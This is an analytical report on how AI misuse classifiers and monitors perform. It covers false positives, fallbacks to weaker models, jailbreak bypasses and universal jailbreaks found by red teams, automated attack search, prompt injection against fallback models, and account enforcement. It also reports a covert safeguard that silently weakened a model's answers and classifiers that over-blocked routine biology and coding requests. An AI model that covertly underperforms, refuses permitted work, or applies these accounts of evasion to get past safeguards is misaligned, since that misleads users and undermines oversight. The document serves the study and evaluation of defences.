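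The overall block rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects. The rate was 72% across the four subjects where any blocking occurred and zero in the other four. The write-up treats the blocks as misfires and points out that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions. With 15 questions per subject, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The test therefore measured that policy more than the classifier's mistakes, though a student's homework question would have been blocked either way.

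In this test each block produced an error message and no answer from Opus 4.8. When several agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job. Where the fallback does work, its cost depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the diverted tasks:

loss = f · (a_strong − a_weak),

where f is the share of tasks diverted and each a is a model's success rate on those tasks.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports figures from several testing organisations, including Vals AI, which ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the difference, so the classifiers must have diverted at least 37.6% of the questions. The diversion can have lowered the score by at most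 6.82 points, because no model can score above 100%, so the gap between the models was small even though f was large.

The gap is probably wider on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a fallback lowers performance most on the work people choose Fable 5 for.

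Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got a plain refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. For them, a_weak was zero.

### A safeguard that users could not see

One safeguard would make Fable 5 give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without notifying users, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety tests. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

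Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible.

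On a service with a million exchanges a day, 0.03% is only 300, but a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request or switch to another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Hiding the action also affects people whose requests never trigger the classifier, because they can't tell whether a poor answer is the model's best or was deliberately weakened.

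Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined these classifiers. Visible safeguards are likely to raise the false-positive rate because attackers who see a block can keep rewording their requests, as they did in the blocking test of self-assessment. To maintain the same protection, the operator needs a wider margin, which blocks more harmless requests. Silent review by self-assessment leaves the answer unchanged, so a false alarm does not disrupt the user's work.

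### The Amazon bypass and the retrained cyber classifier

Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

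Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked out of caution, and to none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart.

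On this view, the "jailbreak" was partly an artefact of the safety margin. In the simple model above, it unblocked requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Had Anthropic set the threshold at 0.8, anyone could have made the same requests without a disguise, and there would have been no bypass to report. A wider margin therefore produces more reported bypasses, even though it leaves fewer harmful requests exposed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, concludes that the only real repair is a classifier good enough to let the defensive request through, because then nobody has to disguise it.

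The argument has two weaknesses. A bypass into the margin shows that d is greater than zero, but not how large it is. The same technique might also work on clearly harmful requests, and comparing the outputs in one report with those of weaker models cannot rule this out. Testers would have to try the technique on requests from the prohibited category to find out.

The exploit code is also hard to place in the margin, because Anthropic's list puts writing exploits under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The miss probably did little damage, since weaker models could write the same code, but it was still a miss under the company's published rules.

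Anthropic worked with the government and retrained the classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It found that the new version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model might still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

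The 99% figure applies to one known technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, retrained guards also did very well on familiar attacks but less well on modified ones, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants. Anthropic acknowledged an increase in false alarms for routine coding and debugging but did not publish its size.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that after the model returned, many users complained that it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group reran its tests and found that the model had not changed. The classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

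If Anthropic's evidence is right that weaker models can do the same work, the cost formula gives little support to this repair, because each additional catch prevents very little harm while the extra false alarms affect many programmers. The repair makes more sense if it was needed to return the model to use, since keeping the model unavailable blocks every harmless request, which amounts to a false positive on each one.

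### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The episode escalated partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has proposed one for cyber jailbreaks, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

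- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

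The sum of the scores determines the level, except that a finding that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance when no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain, so under this scale it would have warranted a much milder response than withdrawing the model.

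Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it has not matched every severity level to a repair. The drawbacks of the three repairs suggest a rough match. For a critical jailbreak, an operator could lower the threshold within minutes and accept many false alarms while it trains something better. A narrow jailbreak that takes great skill to use can wait for retraining and a proper test on harmless traffic. If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, the operator may do best to leave the classifier alone or allow the request openly.

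The scale depends heavily on what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find it before then would have been serious, while the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for one old flaw, but it also means that each release of a stronger public model lowers the score of jailbreaks in other models, even if attackers as a whole become more dangerous.

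The score can also change overnight, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero for discoverability only until somebody leaks it. Judging capability gain requires tests like those Anthropic ran on the Amazon report, and a developer has an obvious interest in reassuring results. An outside body such as CAISI could repeat the tests.

### The biology classifier: 85% fewer fallbacks

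Anthropic had blocked biology much more broadly than cybersecurity. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Dangerous and useful research also overlap. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic released the model with a crude classifier instead of waiting until it had a more precise one, so everyone outside biology got access weeks or months earlier.

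Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 could now help interpret lab results, explain symptoms and support doctors in clinical work. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

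Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish a miss rate for either version, a false-positive rate, or the results of attacks on the new classifier. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the 85% reflects a much better classifier or just a more permissive one.

The reason is that fallbacks add up two different things:

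fallbacks = (harmful requests · recall) + (harmless requests · FPR).

Suppose a service receives 10,000 biology requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The table compares an invented launch classifier with two possible replacements that each trigger 85% fewer fallbacks.

| Classifier | Harmful requests diverted | Harmless requests diverted | Total fallbacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 99 | 9,401 | 9,500 | 99% |
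| Replacement that discriminates better | 99 | 1,326 | 1,425 | 99% |
| Replacement with a looser boundary | 50 | 1,375 | 1,425 | 50% |

The two replacements produce the same number of fallbacks, even though one misses a single harmful request a day and the other misses 50. Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier that caught none of them could produce an 85% drop in fallbacks. Repeating the 120-question exam test would not show how many harmful requests a classifier misses either, since the test contains only harmless questions.

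Rewriting the constitution can also change which requests the classifier is supposed to catch. If Anthropic moved a topic from the blocked list to the allowed list, there would be fewer fallbacks even if the classifier were no more accurate. Meta's new rules on hate speech made its figures hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic says both that the boundary moved to allow more and that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

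There is some reason to think that loosening the biology classifier let through few additional harmful requests. The launch version blocked nearly everything in its field, which put it close to the top right corner of the ROC curve. On any curve of the usual shape, an operator there can remove the most false positives for each additional harmful request missed. Retraining should have improved this trade-off further. But Anthropic considers a single miss in this field potentially catastrophic, so even a small drop in recall would matter, and outsiders cannot check whether recall fell.

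OpenAI compared its two classifiers for child abuse images by estimating both how many images each one flagged and how many abusive images it found. Anthropic could do the same for biology by running both versions of its classifier on one set of human-labelled requests and stored red-team attacks, then publishing the recall of each. It would have to use the same labels for both versions, because otherwise a change in the rules could look like an improvement in the classifier.

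### Fable 5.1: a wider margin and fewer false positives

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, again with a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. The company still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. According to paddo, the company's figure for the cyber safeguards is a 60% reduction.

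A better classifier could achieve both, but changes in what Anthropic allows and what it counts as a false positive may have helped. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had previously restricted, so some requests that used to trigger a fallback no longer do. The system card also defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose, as part of the margin, may not count.

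Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the improvements. This is probably the August change, because Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, so false positives can lose an operator customers as well as goodwill.

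The release also included a measure of how much fallbacks reduce performance on hard technical work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip programming, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The models have identical parameters, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened, although none of those fields is cybersecurity. The scores alone would be weak evidence of a difference, since the gap is between three and four tasks and each score has a standard error of about two points. Anthropic also says the safeguards in that comparison were earlier and less precise, so users may now lose less performance.

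#### When the weaker model is easier to attack

Falling back to a weaker model can make an AI agent less safe when somebody plants malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its normal safeguards running, and paddo reports the results. In one test with a strong automated attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to weaker models. Every successful attack was on one of these fallback models, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model, including 20 on Opus 4.8.

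These counts do not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that never reached it. The classifier had removed the most suspicious requests, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Anthropic's alignment tests provide more direct evidence. With its fallbacks, Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

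The fallback was designed for users who want help with a cyberattack, where a weaker model is safer because it can do less. When an outsider tries to hijack the user's agent, the user is the victim and needs the model that is hardest to manipulate. An operator could handle the two cases separately by sending suspected misuse requests to the weaker model, but pausing the agent or asking the user when the suspicious text comes from a web page or file.

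### Verified access instead of one threshold for everyone

For high-risk dual-use work, no threshold on the text of a request is right for every user. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and a classifier given only the text must score them the same. The two differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has authorised the work. Under verified access, the provider checks this information in advance and relaxes the safeguards for users who pass.

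Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for exploit code a day, 990 from professionals and 10 from criminals. Blocking them all stops 990 harmless requests, and allowing them all lets 10 harmful ones through. Now suppose a verification programme covers 900 of the professionals' requests and mistakenly covers one of the criminals'. If the classifier blocks only requests from unverified users, it stops 90 harmless requests and lets one harmful request through. The base rate is about 0.1% among verified requests and 9% among the rest, compared with 1% overall. By the cost formula, these rates justify a lenient threshold for verified users and make a strict one for everyone else easier to defend.

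Anthropic runs separate programmes for security and the life sciences. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. By September it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. The Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic planned to add it soon. MacRumors (2026) reports that only American companies and individuals in such programmes could use Mythos 5.1, so most of the world's scientists and defenders were still subject to the general threshold.

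Anthropic also offers the stronger model's results without direct access to the model. Its code scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all customers on the Enterprise plan. They receive a list of flaws in their code but cannot give the model their own instructions, so an attacker has far fewer ways to misuse it.

Verification shifts some of the burden of false positives onto applicants. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code in November to look for weaknesses in the developer's own product. It found a simple one, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from the safeguards, the developer would have had to provide an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The developer instead used GLM 5.3, a model with openly available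 parameters, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

This is one person's account, but it is a clear example of blocking with little benefit. If a freely available model can do the task, a jailbreak that unlocked it would have almost no capability gain on Anthropic's own scale. The developer also argues that criminals don't need approval because they can use models without safeguards. That argument is persuasive for tasks those models can do, but much less so for the flaws and exploits that only the strongest models can find, which are the ones Anthropic most wants to control.

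The loss of privacy is harder to avoid than the waiting time. Once a classifier stops blocking an approved user, the main way to discover that someone has stolen the account or lied in the application is later review, which requires records. Anthropic already keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. One commenter cited by paddo also said that the cyber programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation at once. If so, a dishonest employee would get the access that Anthropic had approved for the employer.

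## OpenAI's biology and cyber monitors under repeated government testing

Anthropic has published little about how Fable 5's retrained classifiers hold up against new attacks. OpenAI's record is more informative because the company let a government team, UK AISI, attack its monitors again after repairs. UK AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and had moved on to cybersecurity by the spring of 2026. OpenAI reports fixing the vulnerabilities that the testers found, and new attacks on the biology safeguards became harder to develop. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round that OpenAI has described.

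### A topic filter in front of a reasoning monitor

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to apply safeguards as if it could. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage cascade of monitors.

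The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology. It sends all biology-related text to the second stage, where a language model reasons about the text and places it in a taxonomy. The most serious category is help with weapons. The next is high-risk dual use, which covers practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, followed by low-risk dual use, such as general scientific explanations. The system checks users' messages, the AI agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

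Checking the topic first defeats some disguises, because a request can sound innocent and still be obviously about biology. An attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intention. A false positive at this stage adds only some computing, so OpenAI could start with a recall target. It chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of biology content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, whereas Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic started with a cap on false positives.

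| Stage | What it detects | Tested on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology of any kind | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | Deliberately hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

About a quarter of what the first stage escalates is therefore not about biology. Multiplying the two recalls, which gives 80%, is not a fair way to estimate recall for the whole system, because the first covers all biology content, with labels that OpenAI generated automatically, and the second covers difficult examples that experts labelled by hand. Nobody can tell from these figures how often the topic classifier misses a harmful request whose subject someone has tried to hide.

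The hard cases included borderline questions and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The recall of 0.838 is therefore probably lower than the recall on typical harmful requests. The set is also useless for comparing the two versions, because the earlier one scores zero on its own misses and almost any successor will do better. OpenAI already knew about these attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

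OpenAI did not publish what proportion of the hard cases were harmful, so it is hard to tell from the precision of 0.647 how often the monitor would wrongly block users. If half of the cases were harmful, the odds formula implies that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If a quarter were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 15%. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower because most biology questions are easier to judge, but OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

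### Seven universal attacks and sixteen submissions

UK AISI first tested an older model, o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI patched each of these through moderation or product changes, or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

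OpenAI does not say how many of the 16 it patched and how many it allowed. Allowing the content means OpenAI decided that the test was stricter than its policy. That may well be the right decision, but it doesn't make the system safer as a patch does, so "all resolved" is a weaker result if some of the 16 were allowed.

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some layers but not all. It judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested comparably, but warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

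After launch, OpenAI kept up the search with what it calls a rapid remediation protocol. Reports come from social media, from signs of jailbreaks in production traffic and from a bug bounty. The bounty asks selected researchers to get through a series of steps with a single technique, so it rewards universal jailbreaks and not isolated successes. For each report, a team may:

1. reproduce the attack and confirm that the monitors missed it;
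2. patch the automated systems;
3. update the policy and the tests, so that later versions face the same attack;
4. decide whether a model needs retraining.

The patch comes before any retraining, which makes sense because patching is faster. The updated tests also matter, because without them a later release could reintroduce an old vulnerability without anyone noticing.

### Product fixes, enforcement fixes and classifier training

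By September 2025, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams were meeting about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) divides the resulting repairs into product engineering fixes, fixes to how the system enforced its policy, and further classifier training. Only the classifier training is like the retraining in the earlier cases, and none of the three repairs changes a threshold.

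UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks by hand and with automated tools. OpenAI used them both to train the monitors' classifiers and to measure the improvement. Unless OpenAI kept some of the attacks out of training, the measurement will have overstated the improvement.

OpenAI gives no example of an enforcement fix, but one could be needed if a monitor correctly flags an exchange and the software around it then fails to block the answer or to record the flag against the account. If the answer isn't blocked, the user receives it even if the classifier had excellent recall in testing.

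Among the product fixes were repairs to configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Neither a lower threshold nor retraining can repair a fault like this. If v is the share of harmful traffic that reaches the classifier,

overall recall = v · recall(t).

Lowering the threshold t until the classifier flags everything it receives raises overall recall only to v, the share of attacks that reach the classifier, and blocks every harmless user whose traffic reaches it. Retraining has the same ceiling but causes fewer false alarms. If v is 95% and the classifier catches 90% of the attacks it receives, overall recall is 85.5%. Retraining that lifts the 90% to 99% raises overall recall to about 94%. But if attackers learn of the gap and send everything through it, v falls to zero and neither the old nor the new classifier catches anything.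 To close the gap, the engineers have to route the missing traffic through the classifier, and they don't need new examples of attacks to do that.

Stored test sets don't reveal these gaps because the tester feeds every item straight to the classifier, so v is always 1. UK AISI found them by testing the product end to end. Anthropic had the same kind of fault, in that its biology classifiers never saw contractor traffic.

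An agent has more of these paths than a chatbot because it reads web pages, calls tools and shows its progress as it works. OpenAI warned in the system card that users might briefly see forbidden biological information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. It considered such fragments too vague to do much harm. A more accurate monitor wouldn't remove them, because the text appears before the check is complete.

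American testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

### Cyber jailbreaks, found again at each launch

For its 2026 models, OpenAI used the same arrangement against cyberattacks, with a topic classifier that recognises anything about cybersecurity, followed by a reasoning monitor. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent.

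OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration fault. OpenAI reports that they blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers, but nobody outside the company confirmed that they stopped the jailbreak that had worked on every request. The institute also published the finding, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

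The biology safeguards did better at the same launch. Persistent experts got the model itself to give dangerous answers, but the reasoning monitor flagged the serious cases, and the final system blocked all those that OpenAI had verified. This testing began a year earlier for biology than for cyber. Biology may also be easier to monitor, because fewer harmless users make requests that look like an attacker's.

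#### GPT-5.6: a third detector and a great deal of automated search

With GPT-5.6, previewed in June 2026 and released generally in July, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probes. When one fires, the system stops showing the answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. A false alarm therefore causes a short pause instead of a refusal, and users see less of a harmful answer before it is blocked. OpenAI uses these classifiers for the two larger models in the family and trains them separately for each model.

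OpenAI also used software to search for universal jailbreaks on a scale that human testers could not match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years of work for a single chip. The company tested the best attack it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. By contrast, the attacks on Claude Opus 4 that Cunningham and colleagues measured had severely weakened the model.

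The attack solved 10.0% of the tasks with the original safeguards on and none after further repairs. OpenAI promised to keep the automated search running throughout deployment.

The zero applies to that one attack. In testing for the same launch, a small team of experts at UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, despite OpenAI's 80 chip-years of searching. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its abilities. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch, and that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

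The monitors' own test results also suggest that cybersecurity had more gaps. OpenAI reports recall on hard examples separately for requests, answers and the two together. The table shows these figures as miss rates, along with the combined rate that would result if misses on requests and answers were independent.

| Domain | Requests missed | Answers missed | Both missed, if independent | Missed overall, as reported |
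|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the overall figure, and the three rates may come from different examples. If the overall figure counts an exchange as caught when either check catches it, checking the request as well as the answer halves the misses in biology but hardly reduces them in cybersecurity, because the monitor also misses the request in nearly every cyber exchange where it misses the answer. This would fit a monitor that cannot reliably distinguish an attacker's work from a defender's, since reading more of the conversation does not necessarily resolve that.

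Overall recall on cybersecurity was 81.6% in the preview a few weeks earlier and 80.6% in July. The one-point difference is probably not meaningful, but an operator can block a series of specific attacks without making the monitor noticeably better on average. OpenAI published precision for the 2025 monitors but only recall for these, so it is unknown how many programmers they wrongly block.

#### GPT-6 Astra: more of the repair inside the model

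OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes shifting effort towards training the model itself to withstand jailbreaks. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On jailbreaks about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%.

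The gap between the models is misleading for the same reason as the earlier monitor's misses. OpenAI's attack software wrote these prompts specifically to defeat older models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's scores are better evidence, particularly because half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The scores don't include the effect of the monitors, which would catch some of the prompts that get past Astra.

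The stricter refusals also blocked more harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of Astra, with its safeguards on, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. By the cost formula, if one biology request in 100 is harmful, this change is worthwhile when answering a harmful request is more than about 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it has to be more than about 2,200 times as bad. Helping someone with a biological weapon seems easily bad enough to meet even the second condition.

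OpenAI also ran regression tests, which replay old attacks. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks, or systematic variations on them, produced a working exploit on its benchmark. That is a stronger result than blocking only the original attacks, because retrained guards tend to be weaker against variants. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them.

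Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. This result is encouraging but hard to compare with earlier launches, because OpenAI's account of the red teaming doesn't include any testing by UK AISI. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had mitigated everything four private firms reported, but UK AISI still expected to find more.

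### What it costs to build an attack

If testers always find another jailbreak, repeated repair is justified only if it makes new ones harder or riskier to develop. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, by the end of the collaboration on biology, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags during development. In UK AISI's view, monitoring would probably detect a malicious user who tried this, and the user would eventually lose the account.

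Independent evidence supports the claim that attacks came to require more effort. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The 2026 cyber results, six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6, show no further rise, although they come from different models, topics and tests.

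#### What the testers could see

UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and, for GPT-5.6, the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. During the biology work, OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts. Outsiders have none of these advantages, so six hours is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the time a criminal would need. OpenAI gives testers this access so they can find in a week what might otherwise take months.

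Outsiders may still find the same holes, because they have as long as they like, there are many more of them, and only one has to succeed. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, described attackers and defenders as evolving together and reported that his team had broken every frontier model it had tried. Automated search has also got past deployed safeguards, though The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that one such success took thousands of attempts.

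#### Effort per attack and time to repair

OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that a malicious user would need the model's help for weeks or months. Suppose this user needs access for T days, a universal jailbreak takes F hours to develop, and each one works for L days before OpenAI repairs it. The total effort is then roughly

F · T / L.

If F is 6 hours and T is 60 days, a user whose attack works for the whole period spends 6 hours in total. If OpenAI blocks each attack within two days, the user needs 30 attacks, which take 180 hours. Cutting the lifetime of an attack from 60 days to two helps as much as making attacks 30 times harder to develop, and it may be easier. OpenAI has said since September 2026 that its response team works around the clock. It gave a repair time for the security flaws CAISI found but none for the universal jailbreaks in the same account.

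The formula assumes that every repair makes the attacker start over. If adapting an old attack takes a tenth as long as developing a new one, the 30 attacks take about 23 hours instead of 180. UK AISI expects to find similar jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which suggests that adapting old attacks is the more realistic case, at least in cybersecurity.

OpenAI makes a related argument about cyberattacks, which take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would soon become impractical. The argument holds for narrow jailbreaks, but UK AISI's universal jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks.

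The formula also doesn't cover shared jailbreaks. If 1,000 people use the same one, the six hours come to about 20 seconds each. People who copy the jailbreak set off few flags, because the finished attack is by definition one that the monitors miss. Most warning signs appear while someone is still developing the attack, so an account's flagged failures are among the best places to look for an unflagged success.

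#### Flags and bans

The evidence that bans would come in time is weak. UK AISI tested with the banning system switched off, so its testers never had to start again with a new account. In a separate trial for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. But these testers were attacking steadily and had no reason to hide it. OpenAI did not report how many ordinary biologists the same rules would have queued.

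A ban also deters people less if they can easily come back. OpenAI has some measures against people who return after a ban or spread their requests over several accounts, but it has published no figures on how well these measures work. Losing an account may be enough to stop a curious novice, but a well-funded group would accept the loss and carry on.

A wrongful ban does far more harm than a wrongful refusal, because the user loses the whole service. By Bayes' rule, each independent flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by the monitor's recall divided by its false positive rate. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 1% of a typical user's harmless ones, each flag raises the odds 80-fold. If it flags half of a penetration tester's legitimate requests, each flag raises the odds only 1.6-fold, so it is much weaker evidence that the tester is malicious.

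OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is a coarse tool, but it can stop short of a ban by watching an account more closely, inviting the user to apply for verified access, or withdrawing only the advanced biology and cyber functions. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

With Astra, OpenAI also gives accounts it considers high-risk a model that refuses most dual-use cyber requests, and applies monitors that use more of the user's history. These accounts in effect face a separate threshold, so an attacker's failed attempts make the next one harder even before anyone has repaired the weakness the attacker is looking for. A defender with the same pattern of requests gets the same stricter model, but can avoid it by getting verified. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4%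 of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard access and 92% with the access given to approved defenders.
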